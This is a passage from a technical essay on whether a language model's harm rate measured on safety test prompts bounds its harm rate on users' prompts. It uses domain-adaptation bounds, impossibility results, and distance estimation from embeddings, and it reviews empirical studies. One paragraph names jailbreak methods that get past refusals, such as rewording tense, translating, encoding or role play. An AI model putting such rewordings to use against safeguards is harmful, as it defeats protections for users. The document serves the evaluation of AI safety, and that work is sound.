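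$$R_P\le R_Q+d_1(Q,P)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q|h-h'|,\;\mathbb{E}_P|h-h'|\big\}$$

where d₁ is twice the total variation distance. The last term is the average change in behaviour, over test prompts or users' prompts, whichever is smaller. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in practice and concentrate on the distance. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter moved to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is. It is less safe for a language model in a new setting. When OpenAI added the default confirmation policy to its workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell by more than ten points on identical tasks.

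### The learning-theory bound and λ

The best-known result in the field is Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues. Its purpose is to replace total variation, which nobody can estimate reliably from samples, with a distance that depends only on the prediction rules under consideration. Let G be a class of such rules, for example all linear classifiers on prompt embeddings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule g in G satisfies

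$$\varepsilon_P(g)\le\varepsilon_Q(g)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{G\Delta G}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda$$

- ε_Q(g) and ε_P(g) are the rule's error rates on test prompts and users' prompts. For the rule that always predicts "acceptable", they are the two harm rates.
- The distance term compares disagreements. Take two rules in G and find the share of prompts on which they disagree, once in the test sample and once in the user sample. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules. Computing it requires no verdicts.
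- The square root is a margin for sampling error, with m prompts in each sample. The number v is the VC dimension of G, the largest number of points that rules in G can label in every possible way.
- λ is the smallest combined error that a single rule in G can achieve on both distributions, min over g of ε_Q(g) + ε_P(g).

The proof compares g with g\*, the rule that achieves λ. On users' prompts, the error rate of g is at most that of g\* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most the rate on test prompts plus half the distance. On test prompts, g and g\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates. The error of g on users' prompts is therefore at most its error on test prompts, plus half the distance, plus the combined error of g\* on both distributions, which is λ. The margin accounts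 for using samples instead of the full distributions.

The margin alone can make the bound vacuous. For linear classifiers on 768-dimensional embeddings, which have a VC dimension of 769, the margin is about 4.9, or 490 percentage points, with 10,000 prompts in each sample and δ = 5%. Reducing it to one percentage point would take roughly 5.7 billion prompts in each sample.

λ is a deeper obstacle, because it includes errors on users' prompts and so requires verdicts from deployment. In the running example, every harm rate is below 50%, so the best prediction is "acceptable" everywhere. That rule errs on 0.57% of test prompts and 1.39% of users' prompts, which makes λ 1.96%. To work this out, the laboratory would need to know the deployment rate of 1.39%, the very number it wants to bound. Adding λ to the evaluation rate already gives 2.53%, before the distance and the margin.

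For rare harms, the bound is typically uninformative even though λ is small. If G contains the rule that always predicts "acceptable", λ is at most the sum of the evaluation and deployment harm rates. If no rule in G does better, λ equals that sum, and the bound reduces to the statement that the deployment harm rate is at most itself plus some positive terms. The bound is informative only if one rule in G can identify harmful responses from the prompt alone, on both distributions, much more accurately than always predicting "acceptable".

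Mansour and colleagues generalise the distance to other ways of scoring errors. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change between P and Q in the average loss of one rule measured against another. For simple right-or-wrong errors, it is half of Ben-David and colleagues' distance. Their bound also replaces λ with the error of the best rule for P and the disagreement on Q between the best rules for P and Q. This can make the bound up to about three times tighter, but it still needs deployment verdicts. If the class contains a single rule, as it does for an evaluator who only wants the harm rate, the bound becomes the statement that the deployment rate is at most itself plus the discrepancy.

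In a more useful case, a rule in the class labels users' prompts perfectly, and the same labels apply to test prompts. The gap is then at most the discrepancy, with no extra term. This bound also follows the integral-metric pattern, with the assumption that h belongs to a known set.

Using a different distance does not remove the need for such assumptions. Redko and colleagues list bounds that use the Wasserstein distance or MMD. Nearly all of these bounds add the distance and a further term to the test error, and nobody can estimate that further term without labels from deployment. One bound in their survey has no such term, but its distance compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so estimating it also requires deployment labels.

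### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift combined with either a small distance between the inputs or a small λ is not enough to guarantee accurate predictions, however clever the method. The result covers every method that receives labelled examples from Q and unlabelled examples from P, as a laboratory would if it had test verdicts and a sample of users' prompts. For either pair of conditions and any such method, there is a problem on which the method's predictions are wrong at least half the time, with probability at least one half.

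In a safety version of one of their examples, prompts lie at evenly spaced points on a line, with a small distance ξ between neighbours. Test prompts occupy the odd-numbered points, where the model always answers acceptably, and users' prompts occupy the even-numbered points, where it always answers harmfully. The model's behaviour on any given prompt never changes, so this is pure covariate shift. The Wasserstein distance is ξ, which can be as small as we like, yet the harm rate goes from 0% in the test to 100% in deployment. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because h rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of ξ. L is therefore 1/ξ, and the bound is 1/ξ × ξ = 1, or 100 percentage points, however small ξ is.

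The proof compares two possible worlds. The model does harm on every even-numbered point in one world and on none of them in the other. The test prompts, test verdicts and users' prompts are the same in both worlds, so any forecast computed from them is also the same. But the true harm rates are 100% and 0%, so the forecast must be off by at least 50 percentage points in at least one of the worlds.

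Reweighting the test prompts to resemble users' prompts does not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same test data and users' inputs, but different labels for those inputs. Reweighting does not use these labels. It reduces a classifier's error on users' inputs from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Suppose the model answers half of all possible prompts harmfully, and the test samples uniformly from all of them. Users send prompts either only from the harmful half or only from the other half. If results on one prompt don't help predict results on similar prompts, the laboratory can tell which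 half users are drawing from only when a user's prompt also appears in the test. A match becomes likely once the test and user samples are each about as large as the square root of the number of possible prompts. For ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is 10²⁰ prompts.

These worst-case results prove that some harm function defeats every method. Real models probably do not alternate between safe and harmful behaviour at every step, but a laboratory that relies on a small distance is assuming that its model does not behave this way, and the distance provides no evidence for that assumption.

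### What embeddings can hide

All of this assumes that prompts' positions are meaningful. In practice, the positions come from an embedding model, which may place different prompts at the same point. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) starts with the extreme case of a map that sends every input to one point, which makes every distance between P and Q zero, whatever the inputs were.

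Their main example uses a map that keeps more information. Test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the right-hand half. Users' inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the left-hand half. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" labels both sets correctly, so λ is 0. The map then shifts test inputs right by one and users' inputs left by one, so that both fill the interval from 0 to 1. The distance falls to zero, but the test and user labels are now opposite at every point. A rule that labels a point correctly for the test therefore labels it incorrectly for users, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

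The labels of the original inputs never changed, so the map turned covariate shift into concept shift. An embedding could do the same to safety data if it left out whatever makes the model misbehave, such as an unusual encoding. Choosing an embedding because it makes the test look close to users' prompts is therefore risky. In experiments on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to make two collections indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target collection rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source kept improving.

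They also proved a lower bound. If the labels have different frequencies in P and Q, any rule that works from the embedding must satisfy

$$\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_P\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{embeddings})\big)^2$$

where d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits, and the label distance is at least as large as the embedding distance. Making the embeddings match while the label frequencies differ thus guarantees some error. For rare harms the guaranteed amount is tiny. With harm rates of 0.57% and 1.39% and perfectly matched embeddings, it is about 0.06 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues note that the bound can be loose: in their own interval example it is zero, while the true combined error is 1.

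### Sudden jumps and rare harms

A large Lipschitz constant L makes the bound loose, and language models can have a very large one. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the underlying harm, and cites published attacks that get past refusals by changing the request's tense, translating it, encoding it, or framing it as role play. Suppose such a rewording lies 0.1 away from the original in the embedding and raises the harm rate from 1% to 91%. Then L is at least 900 percentage points per unit of distance, and the bound exceeds 100 points at any Wasserstein distance above about 0.11.

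Redko and colleagues describe a weaker condition, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which allows a share φ of inputs to break the cap. If φ is measured over users' prompts, the same transport argument limits the input effect to φ plus L times the Wasserstein distance. A few jumps no longer make the bound useless, but if 1% of users' prompts lie near a jump, the bound rises by one percentage point, which is far too much for a rare harm.

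Additive bounds generally have this weakness. Suppose a laboratory measures a harm rate of 0.05% in a test, close to OpenAI's forecasts for disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT, and wants to guarantee a rate below 0.1% in deployment. L times the distance must then be below 0.05 percentage points. Even with L at only 1.75, as in the example, the Wasserstein distance would have to be under 0.029, about 1/25 of the example's value.

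A multiplicative bound suits rare harms better. Let r be the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), so that no prompt is more than r times as common among users as in the test. If the model's behaviour is unchanged, the deployment rate is at most r times the evaluation rate. In the example, r is 3, so the bound is 1.71%, and the true rate is 1.39%. With the same r, a harm with a rate of 1 in 100,000 on test prompts would have a rate of at most 3 in 100,000 on users' prompts.

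However, r is infinite if users send anything that the test could never contain. Redko and colleagues conclude that useful estimates of such ratios require prohibitively large samples. Their survey includes bounds based on the Rényi divergence, which averages the ratio instead of taking its maximum. These bounds are less sensitive to a few large ratios, but they are looser. For a fixed model, the version that averages the squared ratio gives 9.5% in the example. A laboratory could instead compute ratios for broad categories of request, which are easy to count, but it would have to assume that the model behaves the same way on test prompts and users' prompts within each category.

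### Choosing an assumption to defend

Kaur's argument that a clean test by itself puts no limit on harm in deployment holds for any distance. Deriving a limit requires a linking assumption, which is a claim about how P relates to Q or how h behaves between them.

The bounds show how much each assumption would lower the limit on the deployment rate. The earlier clean test of 2,100 prompts limits the rate under Q to 0.14%. If we assume only that behaviour does not change after release, the limit on the deployment rate is 100%. If we also assume that the total variation distance is at most 0.3, the limit is about 30%. If we instead add the assumption that L is at most 1.75 points per unit and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.7, it is about 1.4%. If we instead add the assumption that no prompt is more than three times as common among users as in the test, it is 0.43%. A reader of a safety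 case can then ask for evidence for one specific claim instead of arguing about whether the test was "representative".

A laboratory can support some of these claims better than others. Ben-David and colleagues suggest in the impossibility paper that a good assumption should be precise, sufficient for a guarantee, and possible for a subject expert to judge. A Lipschitz cap is precise, and it is sufficient if the distance is small enough, but few experts could reliably judge its value for a language model. A laboratory can refute a proposed cap by finding rewordings that flip a refusal, but failing to find any does not prove that the cap holds. The claim that behaviour is unchanged is easier to support because the laboratory can test with the same system prompt, tools and safeguards that users will get.

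Mansour and colleagues show that if a region contains a share of users' inputs but no test inputs, the discrepancy is at least that share however the test inputs are weighted, provided the class of rules can single out the region. If 5% of users' prompts fall in such a region, at least five percentage points of uncertainty remain until the laboratory tests prompts from it or finds another reason to trust the model there.

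## Estimating distances from samples of text

The bounds assume that we know the distance between Q and P, but a laboratory has only samples of prompts from each. For example, *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives a domain-adaptation guarantee for problems where unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the Wasserstein distance reliably. Samples of text often aren't enough, because the number of prompts and the choice of embedding model can each change the estimate more than a real difference between the test prompts and users' prompts does.

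In the three-prompt example, sampling error is minor. If an evaluator drew two random samples of 100 prompts from the test, the Wasserstein distance between them would average about 0.12, even though both came from the same distribution. This average, the noise floor, is well below the 0.7 between the test and users' prompts, and it falls to 0.012 with 10,000 prompts per sample. The error shrinks this fast, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, because the evaluator only has to estimate the shares of three prompts. Real prompts rarely have identical embeddings, which makes the distance much harder to estimate.

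### Sampling error in many dimensions

Suppose Q fills d dimensions, with d at least 3, and has few extreme values. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved that the expected distance between Q and a random sample Q_n of n points satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(Q,Q_n)\le C\,n^{-1/d}$$

where C does not depend on n. They also show that some distributions do no better than this. Spread Q evenly over a cube and divide the cube into n small ones. A random sample of n points misses about 37% of the small cubes on average. The probability in each empty cube then has to travel a distance comparable to the cube's side, which is n^(−1/d) times the side of the whole. With 10,000 prompts in 20 dimensions, that is 0.63, so each "small" cube is nearly two-thirds as wide as the space it divides.

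Halving the error means halving n^(−1/d), so the sample has to grow by a factor of 2^d, which is 1,048,576 in 20 dimensions. A laboratory with 10,000 prompts would need about 10 billion, whereas in the three-prompt example quadrupling the sample would be enough.

Embeddings with 768 coordinates may vary in fewer than 768 directions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the convergence rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. It also shows that for evenly spread data, no choice of n points achieves a better rate than random sampling, so a laboratory can't get a better rate by choosing its prompts carefully.

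An intrinsic dimension of 20 is realistic for text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with several models and estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each text and its two nearest neighbours. One common way of using BERT gave about 21, and the estimates across all the models ranged from 11 to 81. Some models take an instruction about what the embedding is for, and changing only that instruction moved one model's estimate from 16 (for clustering) to 81 (for search queries). By the formula, halving the error takes about 1,800 times the sample at the low end of the range and about 10²⁴ times at the high end.

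Weed and Bach show that the error shrinks faster at first if the prompts fall into tight clusters. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in the three-prompt example. With 100 topics, each with a radius of 5% of the total spread, this lasts until about 10,000 prompts. After that, the remaining error comes from differences within topics and shrinks slowly. Those differences could well matter for safety, since a harmful request and a harmless one can share a topic.

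Sampling error raises the estimate on average, because the measured distance includes chance differences between the samples as well as real ones. When Q and P differ, chance can still make the estimate from a particular pair of samples too low. An overestimate keeps the Lipschitz bound valid but makes it looser. The upward bias can also be hard to notice, because repeating the measurement with fresh samples would give nearly the same estimate each time. If no two points are more than one unit apart, Weed and Bach's result implies that the distance between Q and a sample of 10,000 prompts exceeds its average by more than 0.012 at most 5% of the time.

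OTDD has a further problem when one label is rare, because its usual shortcut requires estimating the covariance matrix of the inputs with each label. In 768 dimensions this matrix has almost 300,000 separate entries, far too many to estimate from fifty harmful responses.

### Faster convergence and what it costs

Other distances avoid the slow rate. The error in estimating maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) gives the same rate for the sliced distance of order 1, under a mild assumption. The constant in this rate can still depend on the dimension. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) works out this dependence for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak. A distribution of prompts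 on many separate topics probably isn't log-concave.

Entropic smoothing also gives a rate of 1/√n, according to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018), but the guarantee contains a factor that grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(d/2) as the smoothing level ε becomes small. In 20 dimensions, halving ε therefore multiplies the error bound by at least 1,024, and offsetting this takes about a million times as many prompts. So in high dimensions, the guarantee again requires very large samples as the smoothed distance approaches the true one. Heavy smoothing makes the estimate converge quickly, but if the Sinkhorn divergence is computed from squared distances between points, it then approaches the squared difference between the two means and reflects nothing else about the data.

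Only some of these substitutes can replace the Wasserstein distance in a bound. The sliced distance is never larger than the ordinary one, so the true gap can exceed the sliced distance multiplied by the Lipschitz constant. The smoothed transport cost is never smaller than the true cost, so the bound still holds when it is used. The corrected Sinkhorn divergence, however, can be too small. In the three-prompt example, it fell to 0.17, while the true distance was 0.7.

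A difference between distributions can be hard to detect even when the distance estimate converges quickly. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) separates estimation from detection and shows that such tests lose power as the dimension rises, if the difference between the distributions is kept comparable. Suppose, for example, that embeddings follow a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, and users' prompts are shifted by one unit in a single direction. The table gives approximate values for samples of 1,000 prompts, with the MMD kernel width set to the median distance.

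| Measure | True distance | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, exact | 1 | Between 36 and 39 |
| Wasserstein, sliced | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| MMD | 0.020 | 0.028 |

In two dimensions, the same shift would give an MMD of 0.34, and the noise floor would still be about 0.03. The earlier estimate is about as precise as this one, but the MMD it estimates is 17 times smaller.

The exact Wasserstein distance has such a high floor because distances concentrate in high dimensions. The standard deviation of the distance between random points is about half the mean in two dimensions, but under 3% of it in 768. Nearly every pair is then about 39 units apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 users' prompts is about 36 units from a given test prompt, so every transport plan has to move points a long way. The one-unit shift would raise the estimate by only about 0.01. Real embeddings are less extreme because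 they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and in 20 dimensions the standard deviation is about 16% of the mean.

Rare requests are hard to detect with any of these measures. Suppose users' prompts match the test prompts except for a new kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic. The Wasserstein distance and the MMD between the test prompts and users' prompts are then each exactly 1% of their values between the test prompts and the new requests alone. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 1.41, so the new requests produce an MMD of at most 0.014, which is half the floor in the table.

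### What the embedding measures

Even with unlimited prompts, the distance reflects only what the embedding encodes, such as topic, language, length and format. One user might ask which painkillers a grandmother on a blood thinner must avoid, and another might ask which would hurt her without anyone noticing. Many embedding models would place these questions close together because they share a topic and most of their words, although only the second seeks help with a poisoning. A one-line request for a pancake recipe and a long Japanese error log with a request to fix the bug would probably lie far apart, even though both are harmless.

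Large harmless differences can also hide small harmful ones. Suppose the average user prompt differs from the average test prompt by 1 unit in a direction that encodes language, and by 0.1 units in a perpendicular direction that encodes malicious intent. The distance between the averages is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. If the difference in intent disappeared, the distance would fall by only half a percent.

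The estimated distance also depends on how a model turns a text into one vector. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, examine two common methods. One takes the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). When they replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts, the MAUVE score computed from last-token states did not reflect the change. It could likewise miss an instruction at the start of a conversation that switches off a model's caution. The other method, mean pooling, averages the states at all positions, so it gives the same vector to texts whose states have the same average but a different spread. With mean pooling, MAUVE fell almost to zero when 10% of the tokens were junk, and could no longer distinguish moderate damage from severe.

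Kornhardt and colleagues' own measure, SOL, treats each text as a cloud of token states and compares the two collections of clouds by slicing twice. It detected the changes at the beginning of texts. The researchers also found that MAUVE's value depended on the number of texts and clusters, and that with the usual choice of one cluster per ten texts, it was still changing at 5,000 texts.

The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of distance. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) ranked text generators using four distances and five embedding models. The rankings were similar across distances, with rank correlations between 0.922 and 0.997, but changed with the embedding model. Reporting several distances on one embedding is therefore a weak check on the result. Franca and Tong also propose a measure that needs no embedding. It fits a compression model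 to each dataset and counts the extra bits needed to encode held-out text from one dataset with the other dataset's model instead of its own. This is a useful additional check, but because the measure is based on bytes, it presumably also reacts strongly to language and formatting.

Long conversations cause a more basic problem, because many embedding models have a length limit and software often drops any text beyond it. BERT accepts 512 tokens, and Franca and Tong capped their texts at that length. At that limit, the embedding of a 6,000-token conversation covers less than 9% of it, and a harmful request after the cutoff has no effect on the distance. Since most safety benchmarks use a single exchange, cutting users' conversations to their opening messages could make the benchmark and deployment sets look more alike than they are. An evaluator can instead split each conversation into overlapping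 windows and embed them all, but should then compare conversations as groups of windows so that a few very long ones don't dominate the sample.

### Measuring the noise floor

An evaluator can measure the noise floor directly. Genevay and colleagues did so in their experiments by computing the distance between two samples from the same distribution, averaging over 300 runs and plotting the result against sample size. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) likewise includes 72 random-sampling settings beside its 192 settings with a shift. For a test suite and a sample of users' prompts, the procedure could be:

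1. Choose the distance, its settings and at least two embedding models before looking at any results.
2. Split the test prompts into random halves and compute the distance between them. Repeat this a hundred times or more, and record the average and the 95th percentile. Do the same with users' prompts, which may be more varied and so have a higher floor.
3. Compute the distance between test and users' prompts, using samples as large as those halves. A comparison of larger samples would have a lower floor.
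4. Run a permutation test, as described below.
5. Repeat everything at several sample sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 prompts. If the estimate is still falling at the largest size, part of it is still sampling error.
6. For each embedding and sample size, report the estimate, its range over repeated subsamples, the floor and the result of the permutation test.

The permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. The evaluator pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. The evaluator then adds the observed distance to the recomputed ones, and the p-value is the share of this full set that is at least as large as the observed distance. In the three-prompt example with 100 prompts per sample, the recomputed distances average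 about 0.15 and almost none reach 0.7, so 1,000 random splits would typically give a p-value of 1/1,001.

*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that permutation tests keep the rate of false alarms at the chosen level for any finite sample size. This guarantee requires the prompts to be independent. Prompts from the same user or the same test-suite template resemble each other, so the evaluator should keep each user's or template's prompts together when shuffling.

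Shuffling takes fairly little computation for MMD because the matrix of similarities stays the same and only the group labels change, as *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) explains. With the exact Wasserstein distance, one can reuse the pairwise distances but must solve the transport problem again after every shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers an MMD test that needs no shuffling and is hundreds of times faster, but loses a factor of about √2 in power.

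A small difference can be statistically significant. In the 768-dimensional illustration, the estimated MMD would be about 0.034, close to the floor of 0.028, but the floor varies so little between shuffles that the test would easily detect the shift. With enough prompts, almost any two datasets differ significantly, and a test suite will nearly always differ significantly from user traffic. The permutation test is more informative when the answer is in doubt, for example when a laboratory compares this month's traffic with last month's.

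Subtracting the floor from the estimate works for the squared MMD, where 0.034² − 0.028² is roughly the square of the true 0.020. It fails for the exact Wasserstein distance, where the same illustration would leave about 0.01 instead of 1. Repeated subsamples don't fix this, because their range shows only how much the estimate varies, not how far its average is from the true distance.

Dividing by the floor makes distances from different embedding models easier to compare. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of Fréchet distances between sets of pathology images, found that raw distances were not comparable across models, and that dividing each by the model's own floor removed most of the difference. The models still fell into two groups, one sensitive to changes in scanner or stain and the other largely insensitive, so *HistoFID* recommends choosing a model that suits the question. The ratio of distance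 to floor also depends on sample size. In the three-prompt example, the distance is about 6 times the floor with 100 prompts per sample and about 59 times with 10,000, although the shift is the same.

An evaluator can test whether an embedding captures the differences that matter for safety by introducing some deliberately. The evaluator splits users' prompts into two random halves, replaces 1% of one half with prompts that made an earlier model misbehave, and raises that share until the distance between the halves exceeds the floor. If the share has to reach 20%, a small distance between the test prompts and users' prompts is no evidence that users rarely send prompts like the inserted ones.

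## How well distances have predicted performance drops on labelled tasks

A distance that guarantees nothing in theory could still predict performance drops well in practice. Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks with known right answers, such as deciding whether a product review is positive, because they can then measure exactly how much accuracy a model loses on new data. This loss is like the transfer gap, but it counts wrong answers instead of harmful ones. Most of the studies appeared before 2025 and used models far smaller than current chatbots, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons distances failed probably still apply.

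### How to test a distance

A typical study starts with several datasets for one task, for example reviews of books, cameras and clothing. The researchers train a model on one dataset, the source, and measure its accuracy on unused examples from that dataset and on a second dataset, the target. The difference in accuracy is the performance drop. They also compute the distance between the two datasets, usually without the target's labels. They then calculate the correlation between distance and drop across all pairs of source and target. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when the drop increases exactly linearly with distance. Spearman's, ρ, is 1 when ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by drop. A high ρ is enough for ranking pairs by their expected drop, but predicting the size of a drop also requires a regression line that converts distance into percentage points.

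Suppose a study has ten pairs and finds r = 0.5. Fisher's standard method for putting an interval around a correlation converts r to a value z whose sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29. The corresponding interval for r is about −0.19 to 0.86, so distance and drop could be unrelated or very closely related. If r stayed at 0.5, it would take about 16 pairs to exclude zero and about 70 to exclude values below 0.3.

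Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the pairs are independent. Five datasets give 20 ordered pairs, but each dataset appears in eight of them, so one unusual dataset can create a correlation or hide one. A better check is to leave out a whole dataset, fit the regression line to the pairs that don't involve it, and predict the drops for the pairs that do. The researchers can then compare these predictions with guessing the average drop every time. With r = 0.5, the regression line's typical error is only 13% smaller than that of this guess, because the ratio of the two errors is √(1 − r²). The improvement would usually be smaller on new datasets.

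Some studies have too few datasets to test whether a distance predicts performance drops. *Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) tested three systems on Wikipedia articles and Twitter posts. The systems find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and all three had learned from the same collection of news articles. Every system did worst on Twitter. But with only two new datasets to rank, even a meaningless distance has an even chance of getting the order right.

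Trying many distances on the same pairs also inflates the best result. If a study tried 12 independent measures and none was actually related to the drop, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the distance and the embedding in advance, or by reporting every measure they tried.

A laboratory testing a distance on its own safety evaluations would get one pair for each combination of test suite and release. Scoring more categories of harm on the same prompts would not add useful pairs, because all the categories would share one distance. Five suites over four releases would give 20 pairs, which would overlap heavily because the same suites would recur and user traffic changes slowly.

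### Studies in which distance tracked performance

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested whether their optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) could help choose which dataset to train a model on before adapting it to another. They used five collections of small images, two of handwritten digits and one each of letters, Japanese characters and clothing. For each pair, they trained a network on one dataset (the source), retrained its upper layers on the other (the target), and compared its error with that of a network trained only on the target. Closer sources generally led to better results. The letters, rather than the other digits, were closest to MNIST, one of the two digit collections, and were also the best source for it.

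They found a similar relationship for seven text collections, using BERT and only 100 target examples per class. Training on another collection first often gave much worse results than starting from BERT directly, so the choice of source mattered.

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues reran these tests with their faster, sliced version of OTDD. On the images, the exact and sliced distances both had a correlation of about 0.40 with the loss of accuracy. Five collections give at most 20 ordered pairs, and for 20 pairs the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.05 to 0.72. On the text datasets, both versions had a correlation of 0.48. With correlations of 0.40 and 0.48, a forecast's typical error would be only 8% and 12% smaller than that of guessing the average. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had called OTDD "highly predictive", but their results are not directly comparable because they measured relative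 changes in error rather than differences in accuracy.

The relationship was stronger when Nguyen and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast and colours of a single image collection, Tiny-ImageNet, in many ways. They trained a network on each altered version and adapted it to a second collection, CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as distance rose, with a correlation of −0.70 for exact OTDD and −0.74 for the sliced version.

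Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 12 measures on 130 combinations of source and target. The three tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names in text, and judging whether reviews were positive. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each source and tested it on the targets without retraining, which makes their setup closer to a safety evaluation than the OTDD tests are. The table shows the correlations between seven of the measures and the drop in performance.

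| Measure | Word types | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon, on word counts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi, on word counts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure predicted performance drops best on all three tasks. Proxy A-distance was best on word types, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on names, and Rényi divergence on reviews. The Gaussian kernel was the best of four MMD kernels on word types but the worst on names, so an evaluator could not have picked the right kernel without already knowing some of the drops. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings, was nearly useless on two tasks despite its popularity.

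Simple word counts did about as well as the embedding-based distances. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues connect this with an earlier claim that models' labelling errors are mostly on words that were not in their training data. If so, counting those words comes close to measuring the cause of the errors, at least on that task. It is harder to identify a countable feature of prompts that causes harmful responses.

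The differences between measures are less certain than they look in the table. The review task had five domains and so about 20 pairs, which leaves wide intervals of 0.40 to 0.88 around Rényi's 0.72 and 0.01 to 0.74 around the Wasserstein distance's 0.45. Compared with guessing the average drop, forecasting with the best measure would reduce the typical error by 30% on reviews and only 12% on word types.

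Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether their datasets were distinct, and found that they overlapped on nearly every measure. Many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own. They therefore recommend grouping texts by their embeddings instead of treating each dataset as one domain. This would also make sense for user traffic, which mixes topics such as homework, code and medical questions. A single distance averages over all of these topics, but the harm may be concentrated in one of them.

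### Studies in which it did not

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study, *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, with seven language tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. They chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence on word counts because it had performed well in a study by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues. They also distinguished two kinds of performance drop, which most earlier studies had not done.

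Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 75 on dataset C. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points, and one might conclude that the model copes badly with new data. But suppose that a model trained on C also scores only 70 on C. Then C is simply harder, and the first model does better there than a model made for it. The target drop, which compares the first model with the one trained on the target, is 70 − 75 = −5 points. The two drops differ by the difficulty gap, here 90 − 70 = 20 points:

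$$\text{source drop}=\text{target drop}+\text{difficulty gap}$$

The table gives the results for models trained on the source. The correlations are Spearman's, averaged over models. In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in aspect-based sentiment analysis it identifies which feature of a product an opinion is about.

| Task | Average drop (points) | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difficulty gap and source drop |
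|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

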